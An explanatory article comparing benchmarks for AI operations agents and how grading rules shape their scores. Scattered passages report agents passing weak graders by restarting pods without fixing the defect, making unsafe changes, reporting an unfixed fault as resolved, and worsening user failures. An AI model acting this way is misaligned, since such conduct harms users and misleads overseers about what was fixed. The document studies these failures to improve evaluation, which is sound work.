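# How AI coding and operations agents differ across failure types, and why their benchmark scores vary

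## What operations agents do and how they are tested

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping software services available. A large part of it is responding to incidents, in which an engineer has to find out why a service has stopped working properly and fix it. Researchers and software companies now give this job to AI agents. The agent reads a system's monitoring data, decides what has gone wrong and changes the system to try to fix it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for IT operations (AIOps), places such agents alongside copilots, which advise engineers but don't act themselves, and older analytical software.

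How often an agent succeeds depends a lot on what broke. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated incidents in the benchmark *SREGym*. They found that the same agent could handle most incidents of a familiar kind but fewer than one in five of a newer kind, a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

An *agent* here means a language model together with its *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. In that loop, the model writes a command, and the harness runs it, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. Claude Code and Codex are programming harnesses that also work for operations, while researchers built Stratus for SRE. Clark and colleagues ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 under both Stratus and Claude Code and got different scores, so a score measures the model and harness together.

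### An incident from start to finish

Clark and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a service that has the wrong network port. The service is part of Social Network, a working imitation of a social media site built from microservices, which are small programs that each do one job (composing posts, shortening links, looking up users) and call one another over a network. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such applications, starts each program in a unit called a pod, restarts it if it crashes, and stores the routing rules that services use to reach one another. Engineers inspect and change the pods and routing rules with a command-line tool, kubectl.

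The test software breaks only the port setting of user-service. A port is a number that determines which program on a machine gets an incoming connection. Shetty, Chen and colleagues (2024) injected a fault of this kind into the same application on an early prototype of another benchmark, AIOpsLab, and give the port values in *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds*. In their example, other services call user-service on port 9090, and Kubernetes should pass those calls to port 9090 on the pod. After the change, it passes them to port 9999, where no program is listening.

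Users' requests fail. For example, users cannot publish posts because compose-post-service cannot call user-service. The wrong port is the *fault*, the underlying defect, and the failed posts are the *failure*, the problem that reaches users. Clark and colleagues take this distinction from a classic model of system dependability. The model also has a middle term, *error*, for abnormal behavior inside the system that may spread until users notice it.

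Engineers and agents have three main sources of monitoring data. Metrics are measurements over time, such as processor load or the share of requests that fail. In this incident, the failure rate should jump while user-service itself looks idle and healthy. Traces follow a single request from service to service, and here they should break off at the call into user-service. Logs are the lines of text that programs write as they run. They hold the best clue in this incident, because compose-post-service records "Connection refused" each time it tries to reach user-service on port 9090. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a Kubernetes tutorial, explains that a refused connection reached a host where nothing was listening on that port, so the likely cause is a port setting. A timeout means that packets were lost on the way, which suggests a firewall or a bad route.

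In SREGym, agents can query all three sources and run kubectl through a standard tool interface called the Model Context Protocol. Read-only kubectl commands made up 60 to 72% of all tool calls in Clark and colleagues' runs, and agents issued about 19 to 28 of them on average before first changing anything.

The 2024 run by Shetty and colleagues, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model, was shorter. The agent asked for the logs of compose-post-service, found the refused connections, and guessed that user-service was either down or misconfigured. It was up, with no restarts. The agent then requested the service's configuration, saw 9090 in one line and 9999 in the next, and wrote a kubectl command to change the second number. The command failed because the agent had mistyped the name of the namespace, the partition of Kubernetes that holds the application. It read the error message and tried again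 with the right name. Shetty and colleagues put detection at 14 seconds and repair at 36, with an average cost of about 25 cents. (Restarting user-service, which a hurried engineer might well try first, would have achieved nothing, since the pod was fine and the bad routing rule would have survived the restart.)

SREGym requires two submissions from the agent. The first is a *diagnosis*, a prose statement of the fault that caused the failure. A good diagnosis for this incident names user-service and the wrong port, and does not identify compose-post-service as the cause just because the error messages are in its logs. A *grader*, which can be a program or a language model, then determines whether the diagnosis passes. For diagnoses, SREGym uses a language model that compares the agent's text with a reference answer using a checklist.

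Without learning whether its diagnosis was correct, the agent moves on to the *repair*, which several papers call mitigation, and changes the system so that it recovers. After the agent's second submission, a program checks the live system to see whether the fault is fixed, user requests succeed again, and the application's processes and the Kubernetes cluster are healthy. Clark and colleagues count a run as an *end-to-end success* only when the diagnosis is correct and the repair works.

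The wrong port is a relatively easy incident to diagnose because there is a single fault, it doesn't change while the agent investigates, and a log line points almost directly to it. Other *failure types*, classes of incident grouped by where the fault lies or how it behaves, are harder. A bad disk is a fault beneath the application, but its symptoms may look like a database problem. In a *metastable failure*, the system stays degraded after the triggering event has passed, for instance because timed-out requests keep retrying and overload the service again. Testers can also add *background disturbances*, brief and harmless faults alongside the real one, so the first anomaly an agent notices may be unrelated to the incident.

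Scores also depend on chance, because the same agent can pass a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next under the same settings. This is called *run-to-run variation*. Two measures that help describe it are pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that k attempts all succeed.

### Questions, coding tasks and running systems

A high score on one type of test is weak evidence of performance on another, and the types are easy to confuse because they all seem to concern engineering. The simplest tests, such as OpsEval, consist of questions about IT operations. A model might correctly explain what "connection refused" means and still, as an agent, never request the right service's logs. Shetty and colleagues similarly objected that question-answering is far removed from the debugging and multi-step repair that real incidents require.

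Coding benchmarks require agents to act, but on something that doesn't change on its own. SWE-bench gives an agent issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and uses automated tests to check whether the agent's code changes solve them. Terminal-Bench, published in January 2026, sets hard tasks at a command line and also uses tests to judge the outcome. Many such tests would miss the wrong-port incident because no program in Social Network contains a bug. Each program could pass its own tests, and the defect appears only when Kubernetes routes traffic between them.

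A third family of tests uses incidents in a running system. In a *live benchmark* such as SREGym, AIOpsLab or ITBench, traffic keeps flowing while the agent works, and the agent's actions affect the system and can harm it. Live problems take a lot of work to make. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that coding benchmarks can draw on existing GitHub issues, whereas someone has to engineer each operations problem and its environment. SREGym has 90 problems, which leaves few for each failure type.

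*Recorded benchmarks* avoid some of these problems. The agent reads stored logs, metrics and traces but cannot change anything. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. Its developers produced each fault in a running system, checked that it had taken effect, and stored a snapshot. The agent investigates with the usual diagnostic commands, which return stored results. Because every agent has access to the same evidence, their diagnoses can be compared more fairly than on a live system.

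Clark and colleagues think snapshots reduce troubleshooting to sorting through logs. That seems too harsh on *Cloud-OpsBench*, where the agent still has to choose its own tools and targets. But they are right that a snapshot does not change in response to what the agent does. The agent cannot change the port, check whether the errors stop, and think again if they do not, so a recorded benchmark cannot grade a repair. The AIOpsLab team considered replaying past incidents but dropped the idea. In their *AIOpsLab* conference slides, Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025) list obstacles including that companies keep incident data private and that operations work allows a very large range of actions. The range matters because a recording shows only the effects of actions that someone took at the time.

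### From separate tasks to whole incidents

AIOpsLab, which Microsoft researchers and their university partners released in its full form in January 2025, was live, but it cut each incident into four kinds of task and scored them as separate problems:

- *Detection*: is anything wrong?
- *Localization*: where exactly is the fault?
- *Root-cause analysis*: what category of cause does it belong to?
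- *Mitigation*: can the agent repair it?

A single wrong port could be used to create several problems, each with its own answer. The localization problem in *AIOpsLab* (2025) accepts only the exact name "user-service", and the agent does not have to repair anything.

The mix of tasks affects the average. *AOI* (2026), a later project that trains diagnosis agents on the benchmark, lists 86 problems: 32 for detection, 28 for localization and 13 each for root-cause analysis and mitigation. Seventy percent of them therefore stop before anyone has explained the fault, let alone repaired it. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab, which is undated, reports the four tasks separately. Four of its entries use GPT-4, a model now several generations old, in different harnesses:

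| Harness with GPT-4 | Detection | Localization | Root-cause analysis | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpsAgent | 100% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
| FLASH | 100% | 46% | 36% | 55% |
| ReAct | 77% | 54% | 45% | 36% |
| Plain shell access | 69% | 62% | 41% | 27% |

FLASH scored higher on mitigation than on root-cause analysis, and the agent with plain shell access ranked first at localization and last at mitigation. These scores can't be used to work out how often an agent would have handled a whole incident correctly. Even if FLASH's root-cause and mitigation scores had come from the same incidents, it could have both explained and repaired anywhere from none to 36% of them.

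*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, February 2025) is the other early benchmark. Its 94 scenarios cover SRE, security compliance and cost management. The 42 SRE scenarios are based on incidents in IBM's own products, and the team's agents, running on leading models of the time, resolved 13.8% of them. Some AIOpsLab tasks require the agent to detect a problem itself, whereas ITBench starts from an alert, such as a high error rate on a named service. The agent's goal is to clear that alert, which it can sometimes do without removing the fault. ITBench also assesses diagnosis and repair separately.

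The 59% overall accuracy that Chen and colleagues reported for FLASH on AIOpsLab includes credit for merely detecting that something was wrong, so comparing it with the 13.8% on ITBench does not show that ITBench was four times as hard. Both figures are also out of date. Clark and colleagues carried 34 problems over from the two benchmarks into SREGym, where Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83% of them when there were no background disturbances. The graders differ, so this is not an exact measure of progress, but the old problems are plainly less difficult for a good agent than they were.

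Later benchmarks have moved toward judging the whole incident. Clark and colleagues favor this because evidence and actions early in an incident shape later decisions. For example, an agent that has read the refused connections and compared the two port numbers already knows most of what it needs for the repair, while an agent that has settled on the wrong service carries that mistake forward. SREGym therefore lets the agent investigate the broken system in any order before it submits, rather than prescribing a sequence of detection, localization and analysis.

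## End-to-end success: the right diagnosis and a working repair

An agent's end-to-end success rate is the share of runs in which it both diagnoses the incident correctly and repairs it. This rate can't be calculated from separate diagnosis and repair scores alone. Suppose an agent diagnoses 70% of incidents correctly and repairs 70%. If it repairs exactly the incidents it diagnosed correctly, its end-to-end rate is also 70%. If every failed repair is on an incident it diagnosed correctly, the rate is only 40%. In general, with a diagnosis rate *d* and a repair rate *m*, the end-to-end rate is at most the smaller of the two and at least *d* + *m* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative).

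The missing number is the repair rate among correctly diagnosed runs:

end-to-end rate = diagnosis rate × repair rate after a correct diagnosis

When Clark and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on SREGym without background disturbances, it gave a correct diagnosis in 72.6% of runs and went on to repair the system in 83.6% of those. The product, 60.7%, is its end-to-end rate. Multiplying instead by its repair rate over all runs, 75.6%, would give 54.9%. That is too low, because the agent repaired a failure more often when it had identified the fault. (The 83.6% follows from the paper's overall results. A separate table in the paper puts it at 79.8%, and the two sets of figures disagree slightly for most of the other agents as well.)

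### SREGym's overall results

Clark and colleagues tested four pairs of harness and model on all 90 live problems: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Stratus with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Each pair attempted each problem three times in a quiet system and three times with background disturbances, for 270 runs per pair in each setting. Every five minutes, the test software picked two types of disturbance at random, such as a brief pod crash or a burst of load, and ran each for two minutes. Runs timed out after 30 minutes.

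Earlier versions of the paper contain other numbers. The fourth version, dated 17 November 2026, has these, with the quiet system first and the disturbed system second:

| Agent | Diagnosis | Repair | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 65.5% | 54.8% / 40.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 65.2% / 64.0% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
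| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3% / 38.9% | 60.6% / 57.3% | 32.9% / 30.4% |

The ranking depends on the column. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the most failures in a quiet system, yet it came six points behind Claude Code, with the same model, on end-to-end success. For the three strongest pairs, the percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs, and these show where the difference arises:

| Outcome in a quiet system (270 runs) | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 |
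|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, working repair | 164 | 148 | 144 |
| Correct diagnosis, no working repair | 32 | 18 | 45 |
| Wrong diagnosis, working repair | 40 | 64 | 32 |
| Wrong diagnosis, no working repair | 34 | 40 | 49 |

Stratus made 212 working repairs to Claude Code's 204, but 64 of Stratus's repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. It failed to repair only 18 of the failures it diagnosed correctly. Clark and colleagues credit its high repair rate to the harness, which can undo a failed change and try again. Codex correctly diagnosed almost as many failures as Claude Code but left 45 of them unrepaired. Stratus and Codex finished within two points of each other on end-to-end success, but a developer would have to improve diagnosis in Stratus and repair in Codex.

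Background disturbances mostly hurt diagnosis. Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell by ten points while its repair rate held steady, so the number of runs it repaired after a wrong diagnosis rose from 40 to 61. Clark and colleagues saw all the agents treat the first plausible anomaly as the incident, even when it was a harmless disturbance. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 also lost 13 points on repair and often ran out of time.

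Using more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) did not lead to more success. In a quiet system, Codex used about 2.0 million tokens per run, more than twice as many as Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, but its end-to-end success rate was slightly lower. Codex was the fastest, though, with a mean time to repair of just over six minutes, compared with about 12 for Claude Code and 13 for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6.

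Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched a version for operations in October 2026. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% end-to-end success on SREGym. The chart is labeled "SREGym-Lite", which suggests a reduced version of the benchmark, so the result isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's 60.7%. Even so, 60.7% probably understates what the best agents can do now.

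### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Agents often repair the system even after submitting a wrong diagnosis. In a quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 did so in 62% of the runs it misdiagnosed, Claude Code in 54% and Codex in 40%. The rate for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 is uncertain because the paper's results conflict. The overall repair rate of 60.6% implies that it repaired the system in 47% of the runs it misdiagnosed, but the results for separate groups of problems average about 40%, which implies 22%.

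Clark and colleagues found two common explanations in the agents' records. One is that the agent recognizes a symptom and takes an action that often helps, without knowing the cause. For example, the command that Claude Code and Codex used most often to change the system was a kubectl command that restarts a service, which can clear some problems whatever their cause.

The other explanation is that the agent finds the fault late, after its first fix fails and it forms a new hypothesis. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts and 66 read-only commands after a wrong diagnosis, against 1.9 attempts and 17 commands after a correct one. SREGym grades the diagnosis that the agent submits before starting the repair, so finding the fault during the repair doesn't improve the diagnosis score. Some of the 64 repairs that look like luck probably happened because the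 agent had found the fault by then. Under disturbances, Stratus persisted much less, averaging only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis.

One can object that users want the service back and don't care whether the agent can explain the failure. Engineers themselves often roll back a suspect release first and study it afterwards. Rachleff and colleagues complain that earlier agents attempted large code changes when a rollback or some extra capacity would have been enough. By this standard, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the four in a quiet system, because it had the highest repair rate there.

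A service can recover while the fault stays in place. SREGym is better at detecting this than a test that only watches an alert, because its repair check covers the fault as well as successful user requests. Even so, a cause can remain in its metastable failures, where a bad setting such as an overly aggressive retry policy triggers the overload, and a tight limit on processor time or memory makes the system vulnerable to it. Agents sometimes restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, but they almost never discovered the limit. If the limit remained, another surge could bring the overload back.

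A wrong diagnosis can also lead an agent to change things that are not broken. In one SREGym problem, the front end of an online shop was missing an environment variable, a setting supplied to a program from outside its code. Stratus never inspected the front end. It attributed the fault to another service's low memory limit, and raising that limit did not fix the problem. An engineer who took over at that point would have a misleading explanation and an extra change to undo.

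Which rate matters most depends on the agent's job. Some products only investigate. Datadog's Scout 1.0 examines production alerts before a human engineer starts work (Sugue, 2026, *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*), so its users depend on the diagnosis. The end-to-end rate is more useful for an agent that closes incidents alone, because no one else is there to notice a wrong diagnosis.

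### Knowing about a fault and choosing a repair

Models score much higher on tests that don't require them to act. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, maintains SRE-skills-bench, a question-based test of cloud settings, Kubernetes and code changes. The tasks Rootly has described are multiple-choice. Rootly's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that the model scored 90.4% overall and 94.5% on the Kubernetes questions. On SREGym, where the applications run on Kubernetes, agents using the same model reached end-to-end success rates of at most 60.7% and 54.8%.

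The tasks differ too much for the 30-point gap to measure anything in particular, since a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options and a live system doesn't.

The question scores also rank models differently from investigations. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 94.7%, four points above the less expensive Sonnet 4.6. Yet on Rootly's private tests, which use real incidents, the two were about equally accurate at finding root causes, and Sonnet sometimes did better. Rootly attributes this to Sonnet's habit of reasoning briefly while it collects data and at length while it forms a diagnosis, which fixed question sets cannot measure. Rootly has not released those tests, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

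A model may also identify the fault correctly and still choose the wrong repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2Act, a benchmark designed to isolate the choice of repair. It has 302 recorded incidents from Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, covering eight types of fault in six services. The model receives logs, metrics and the system's state, and must name the faulty service and the type of fault, then propose a single repair plan. The plan consists of one of seven operations (such as restarting a service, adding copies of it or raising a memory limit), a target, and any details the operation needs. The plan passes only if it is on the incident's list of valid plans.

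Five models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families got the best results, with retrieved reference material added to their prompts. They identified the right service in 91.4 to 99.7% of incidents but gave a valid plan in only 36.8 to 60.3%. Even when a model identified the right service and type of fault, its plan was invalid 39.5 to 62.0% of the time.

Results varied widely by type of fault. All five models gave a valid plan for every case of processor overload, which is fixed by adding copies of the service. They did almost as well with crashed pods and slow networks, where a restart is enough. All five scored zero on faults in DNS, the system that translates service names into network addresses. Qi and colleagues point out that the tempting fix, restarting the affected service, leaves the broken name rule in place.

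These zeros account for much of the overall result. DNS faults make up 96 of the 302 incidents and, across the five models, 480 of the 755 invalid plans. On the other 206 incidents, the best model, from the GLM family, produced a valid plan about 88% of the time. A score of zero for every model also suggests that the required format played a part. Qi and colleagues note that the DNS plans often omitted the dependency that needed repair, and that 30% of all invalid plans combined a plausible operation with an unacceptable structure. On a live system, an incomplete command usually produces an error message, so the agent can correct the command, as the GPT-4 agent did when it mistyped a namespace.

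Qi and colleagues also re-created all 302 incidents on a live system and carried out the Qwen model's plans. In 146 cases the plan was on the valid list, and it restored the service each time. However, the count excluded plans that were not on the list, so it doesn't show whether any of those would have worked too. I therefore trust R2Act more on which repairs are hard to choose than on how often a live agent would choose wrongly.

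SREGym's agents, which could observe the effect of a change and try again, failed less often after a correct diagnosis, in 12 to 31% of such runs by Clark and colleagues' own count. *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, grades only the repair. Agents in its benchmark, TraceRoot, read logs and edit the faulty source file, and a program then tries to reproduce the original failure. Three models with reasoning enabled each fixed all five incidents. Three without it fixed one each, mainly because they never finished their work. Grading written reports would miss this weakness. Five incidents is a very small sample, but the results show why a benchmark needs to run repairs to test them.

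### When incidents keep arriving

SREGym gives an agent one problem at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on maintaining a running application while about 60 faults arrived over an hour, at an increasing rate, followed by 30 minutes with no new faults. No one told the agent when an incident began. It had to decide which alerts in a growing list belonged together, find the cause and repair it. Some faults came from code changes that had passed the service's own tests, so the right response might be to roll back a release or correct the source code.

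The benchmark's score divides this work into three stages. For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent groups its alerts correctly and 0 otherwise, *b* is 1 if it locates the fault, and *c* is 1 if it repairs it. The score is 100 times the average, over all faults, of

(*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

Because the terms are products, an agent gets credit for locating a fault only if it has also grouped the fault's alerts, and for a repair only if it has completed both earlier stages. In an example from Tian and colleagues, an agent completes all three stages for one of four faults, groups the alerts for another but gets its cause wrong, and gets no credit for the other two. The credits are 1, 1/3, 0 and 0, for a score of 33.3. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as deleting the benchmark's namespace, halves the score, though no agent did this.

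Unlike an end-to-end success rate, this score includes partial credit. An agent that grouped and located every fault but repaired none would get 66.7.

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of them with two models each, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These are seven of the 19 results, each an average over three applications:

| Method and model | Alerts grouped | Fault located | Fault repaired | Score |
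|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ORBIT, GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

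Keep-agent, which had the best score, uses fixed rules to group alerts and calls a language model once per turn to diagnose faults and plan repairs. Runbook, which came second, uses no language model and instead looks up each alert in a table and runs the scripted action listed for it. ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues built to keep track of incidents over a long run, earned almost all of its points by grouping alerts.

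No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. Across all 57 runs, only three faults passed all three stages, all by Keep-agent on Online Boutique. Repairs were rare partly because agents responded to accumulating faults with many more reports but not many more actions. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, went from about 4 reports per turn to 36. When agents acted, they usually chose the right service but applied a remedy that didn't fix it. ReAct took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults it never repaired.

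Two attempts at the same type of fault show how much the choice of action matters. In both, a service had a bad image tag, the label that specifies which build of a program Kubernetes should run, and the remedy was to roll back. Keep-agent rolled the service back about three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered a couple of minutes before the test software withdrew the fault. Claude Code also identified the affected service, but it first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the safety rules rejected. It started the rollback only two minutes before the fault was withdrawn, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

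Tian and colleagues found that Codex and three other methods left users worse off when run with Kimi K2.5, causing 24 to 50% more failed or slow requests than when no agent intervened. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods reduced the damage.

The test conditions make these results a poor guide to the limits of frontier agents. Tian and colleagues kept each run under $8, and they say neither model is the most capable available. The benchmark calls the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds. About six faults are active at a time, with peaks of 10 or 11. This load is meant as a stress test and is well above that of a typical hour. The test software removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair after that does not count. On SREGym, with a single incident to handle, Codex and Claude Code took about 6 and 12 minutes on average to complete a repair, so many of these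 faults would have been removed before they finished.

Scores also depend on the choice of faults. On one application, ReAct scored 20.1 on the fault schedule that all the methods shared, but 7.3 and 17.0 on two other random schedules.

Tian and colleagues also gave ReAct with Kimi K2.5 shorter runs in which every fault remained until the end. It repaired 50% of the faults in runs with five faults and 18% in runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Its score for grouping alerts fell far less, from 80% to 73% and then 69%. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, including the cluster and the time between turns, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop.

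Even with five faults, ReAct completed all three stages for only 16.7% of them. It located 20% and repaired 50%, so it repaired at least 30% without being credited with a correct location. SRE-Marathon accepts a location only if it exactly matches a name on the benchmark's list, so ReAct may have explained some of those faults correctly but been marked wrong for its wording.

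## How the grading rule changes the score

The exact-match rule that Tian and colleagues use for fault locations is one of several ways to decide whether an agent has succeeded. A repair may count as a success if the alert clears, if the services are running, or if the system stays healthy under load and after a restart. A diagnosis may count if it matches a stored label or if a language model judges it correct. Developers choose among these rules partly for convenience, and the choice can change a score by 30 points or more even if the agent does the same thing.

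### When a repair counts

The original ITBench, by Jha and colleagues, uses the simplest rule, under which an agent passes as long as the alert clears. This rule is easy to automate, and it matches what an on-call engineer sees first.

Restarts are hard to grade under this rule. In one type of ITBench incident, a service's cache grows until it exhausts the memory. A restart empties the cache, so the errors can stop and the alert can clear, but the cache then starts to grow again. Clark and colleagues report that repeatedly restarting pods is enough to "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. A script that only restarts pods and diagnoses nothing would therefore score 44% on that set.

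Checking that services are running is no more reliable, since user-service was running throughout the wrong-port incident. A check on users' requests, like SREGym's, would catch that fault.

The result also depends on when the grader checks the system. If an agent changes a setting in a running program but not in the stored configuration, the repair lasts only until the program restarts and reads the old value. Clark and colleagues argue that for metastable failures, a grader has to keep monitoring the system to tell recovery from relapse.

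### Incident-Arena's two gates

Incident-Arena, a live benchmark from fall 2026, builds this into its grading. Its 20 human-written tasks cover a Slack-like messaging system (13 tasks), the business software Frappe (six) and the online shop Saleor (one). For each run, the test software starts the application on a temporary Kubernetes cluster, plants one to three faults and keeps sending simulated user traffic. The agent has an hour and declares when it has finished.

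The developers tested ten model configurations, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each in a coding harness such as Codex or Claude Code. Each model attempted every task three times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it deliberates. This produced 150 runs per task and 3,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 59%.

The developers also tested the grader by running a scripted copy of the reference repair, which should pass, and an agent that did nothing, which should fail. Both gave the expected result on all 20 tasks. This is a basic check, but a grader that clears an alert after any restart might fail a similar one.

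A run has to pass two gates. Broadly, the outcome gate covers whether the service recovers, and the safety gate covers whether the agent avoided harmful or forbidden changes. The developers' table gives these counts:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both gates | 1,139 | 38% |
| Passed only the first gate listed | 990 | 33% |
| Passed only the second gate listed | 246 | 8% |
| Passed neither | 625 | 21% |

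Grading on the first gate alone would pass 2,129 runs (71%), and grading on the second alone would pass 1,385 (46%). Requiring both lowers the score to 38%. The effect is larger on some tasks. On one, all 150 runs passed the first gate but only 15 passed the second.

It is unclear which gate is which. If the gates follow the order in the table's title, outcome and then safety, 71% of runs recovered the service and 46% were safe. The developers' account of the safety failures supports this order. They say that 145 runs failed a safety check because the agent moved a database maintenance window to another unsafe time. Only 26 runs failed the first gate on the three tasks built around such windows, so it can hardly be the safety gate. But the developers also say that 340 runs failed only on outcome, and the table allows at most 246 such runs if outcome comes first. The two statements cannot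 both fit the table, so the percentages are best read as the effect of dropping one gate, without specifying which.

A grader could instead check whether the agent made every change in the reference solution. Agents did so in 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with a usable record of actions, or 55%, but only 966 of those 1,638 runs passed. In some of the rest, the agent declared itself finished while a backlog was still draining or a restart was in progress. In others, it kept making changes after the fix was complete and broke a limit. This rule would also unfairly fail 73 runs that passed without the full set of reference changes.

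A single look at the system would have hidden many weak repairs. In 782 of the failed runs, the agent's change was in place when it declared itself finished but would not have lasted through a restart or the next trigger. In 756, the service was still outside its limits under traffic when the agent stopped. (A run can be in both groups. The developers count 1,948 failures here, although their gate table implies 1,861.)

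An agent's own report is a poor substitute for either gate. In a separate experiment, the developers altered one task so that a process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent still reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write that happened to succeed just before the fault came back. The agent seems to have been overconfident rather than dishonest in these runs, and all 11 failed the outcome checks. On the unaltered task, it repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

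*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* concludes that agents should gain a level of authority only when tests at that level show both recovery and acceptable side effects. By that standard, 38% is the figure to use, because a run that restores the service through an unsafe change fails the side-effects requirement.

### When a diagnosis counts

A program can grade a diagnosis by comparing it with a label, as AIOpsLab does with the name of the faulty service. This takes little work and gives the same result every time. Clark and colleagues object that labels are often ambiguous and overlap. A wrong port, for example, is both a network fault and a configuration fault. They also say that, in their experience, agents often report the right cause but fail because their answer doesn't match the label.

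*Cloud-OpsBench* makes wording matter much less by giving the agent the list of allowed components and fault types in advance. This also makes the agent's job easier than that of an engineer, who gets no list. The score still depends on how much of the label has to match. On Online Boutique, OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases, but named both the right component and the right fault type in only 68%.

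An agent can also identify the right type of fault but the wrong component. On Train Ticket, a booking application with 41 services, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus chose the right type of fault in 79% of cases but the right component in only 67%. Several services share a database, and when it fails, the errors appear in their logs. An agent may therefore recognize a database fault but blame one of those services.

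SREGym's language-model judge instead answers nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis, and gives its evidence and a level of confidence for each answer. The questions, slightly shortened, are:

| Part | Questions |
|---|---|
| Location | Does the diagnosis name the component where the fault began? Does it distinguish that component from others that failed as a result? Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? |
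| Mechanism | Does it identify what was changed, such as a port or a memory limit? Does it give concrete details, such as the wrong value? Does it avoid naming an unrelated type of fault? |
| Scope | Does it avoid blaming components that were not involved? Does it include all the components that were? Does it describe the effects correctly? |

Each part's score is the share of its three questions answered yes, and the total is the average of the three parts:

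total = (location + mechanism + scope) / 3

Each of the three parts has three questions, so the total score is the number of yes answers divided by nine. A diagnosis needs at least 7/9 to pass. Clark and colleagues chose this threshold so that a diagnosis fails if it misses a whole part, because the other two parts can contribute at most 6/9.

In the wrong-port incident, a diagnosis that blames compose-post-service fails all three location questions, so it fails overall. A diagnosis that names user-service and its port can still pass with seven questions right, even if it omits the port numbers and the effect on users.

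However, the rule doesn't require an agent to identify the mechanism to reach the threshold. Suppose an agent writes only that user-service is misconfigured and that posts fail as a result. It could earn all three points for location, all three for scope and one for mechanism because it has not named a wrong type of fault. That would give it seven points without mentioning a port, though a strict judge might well refuse one of them.

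To test the judge, Clark and colleagues had a domain expert grade 100 diagnoses independently. Sonnet 4.6, the model they use as judge, agreed with the expert on 95 of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa was (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.90.

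They then had two other models grade the same 100 diagnoses. GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on 85 and Kimi K2.5 on 88, but the two models agreed with each other on 97. Clark and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of judge. However, these figures also imply that both models contradicted the expert on the same 12 diagnoses. If the expert was right, the models agreed partly because they made the same errors.

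Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on 12 of the 100 diagnoses. The sample was stratified, so that rate may not hold across all of SREGym's runs, but it is large compared with some of the gaps between agents. For example, Claude Code's diagnosis rate in a quiet system was less than three points above Codex's. Sonnet 4.6 also graded the agents that ran on Sonnet 4.6, and 100 diagnoses are too few to rule out a small bias in their favor. The checklist is good enough to separate an agent at 70% from one at 40%, but differences of a few points are less reliable.

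If every task contains a real incident, grading cannot identify an agent that always reports a fault. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* therefore includes control tasks with no fault, where the correct answer is "no incident." It also reports near-perfect agreement between human judges and its automated scoring.

### When extra causes cost points

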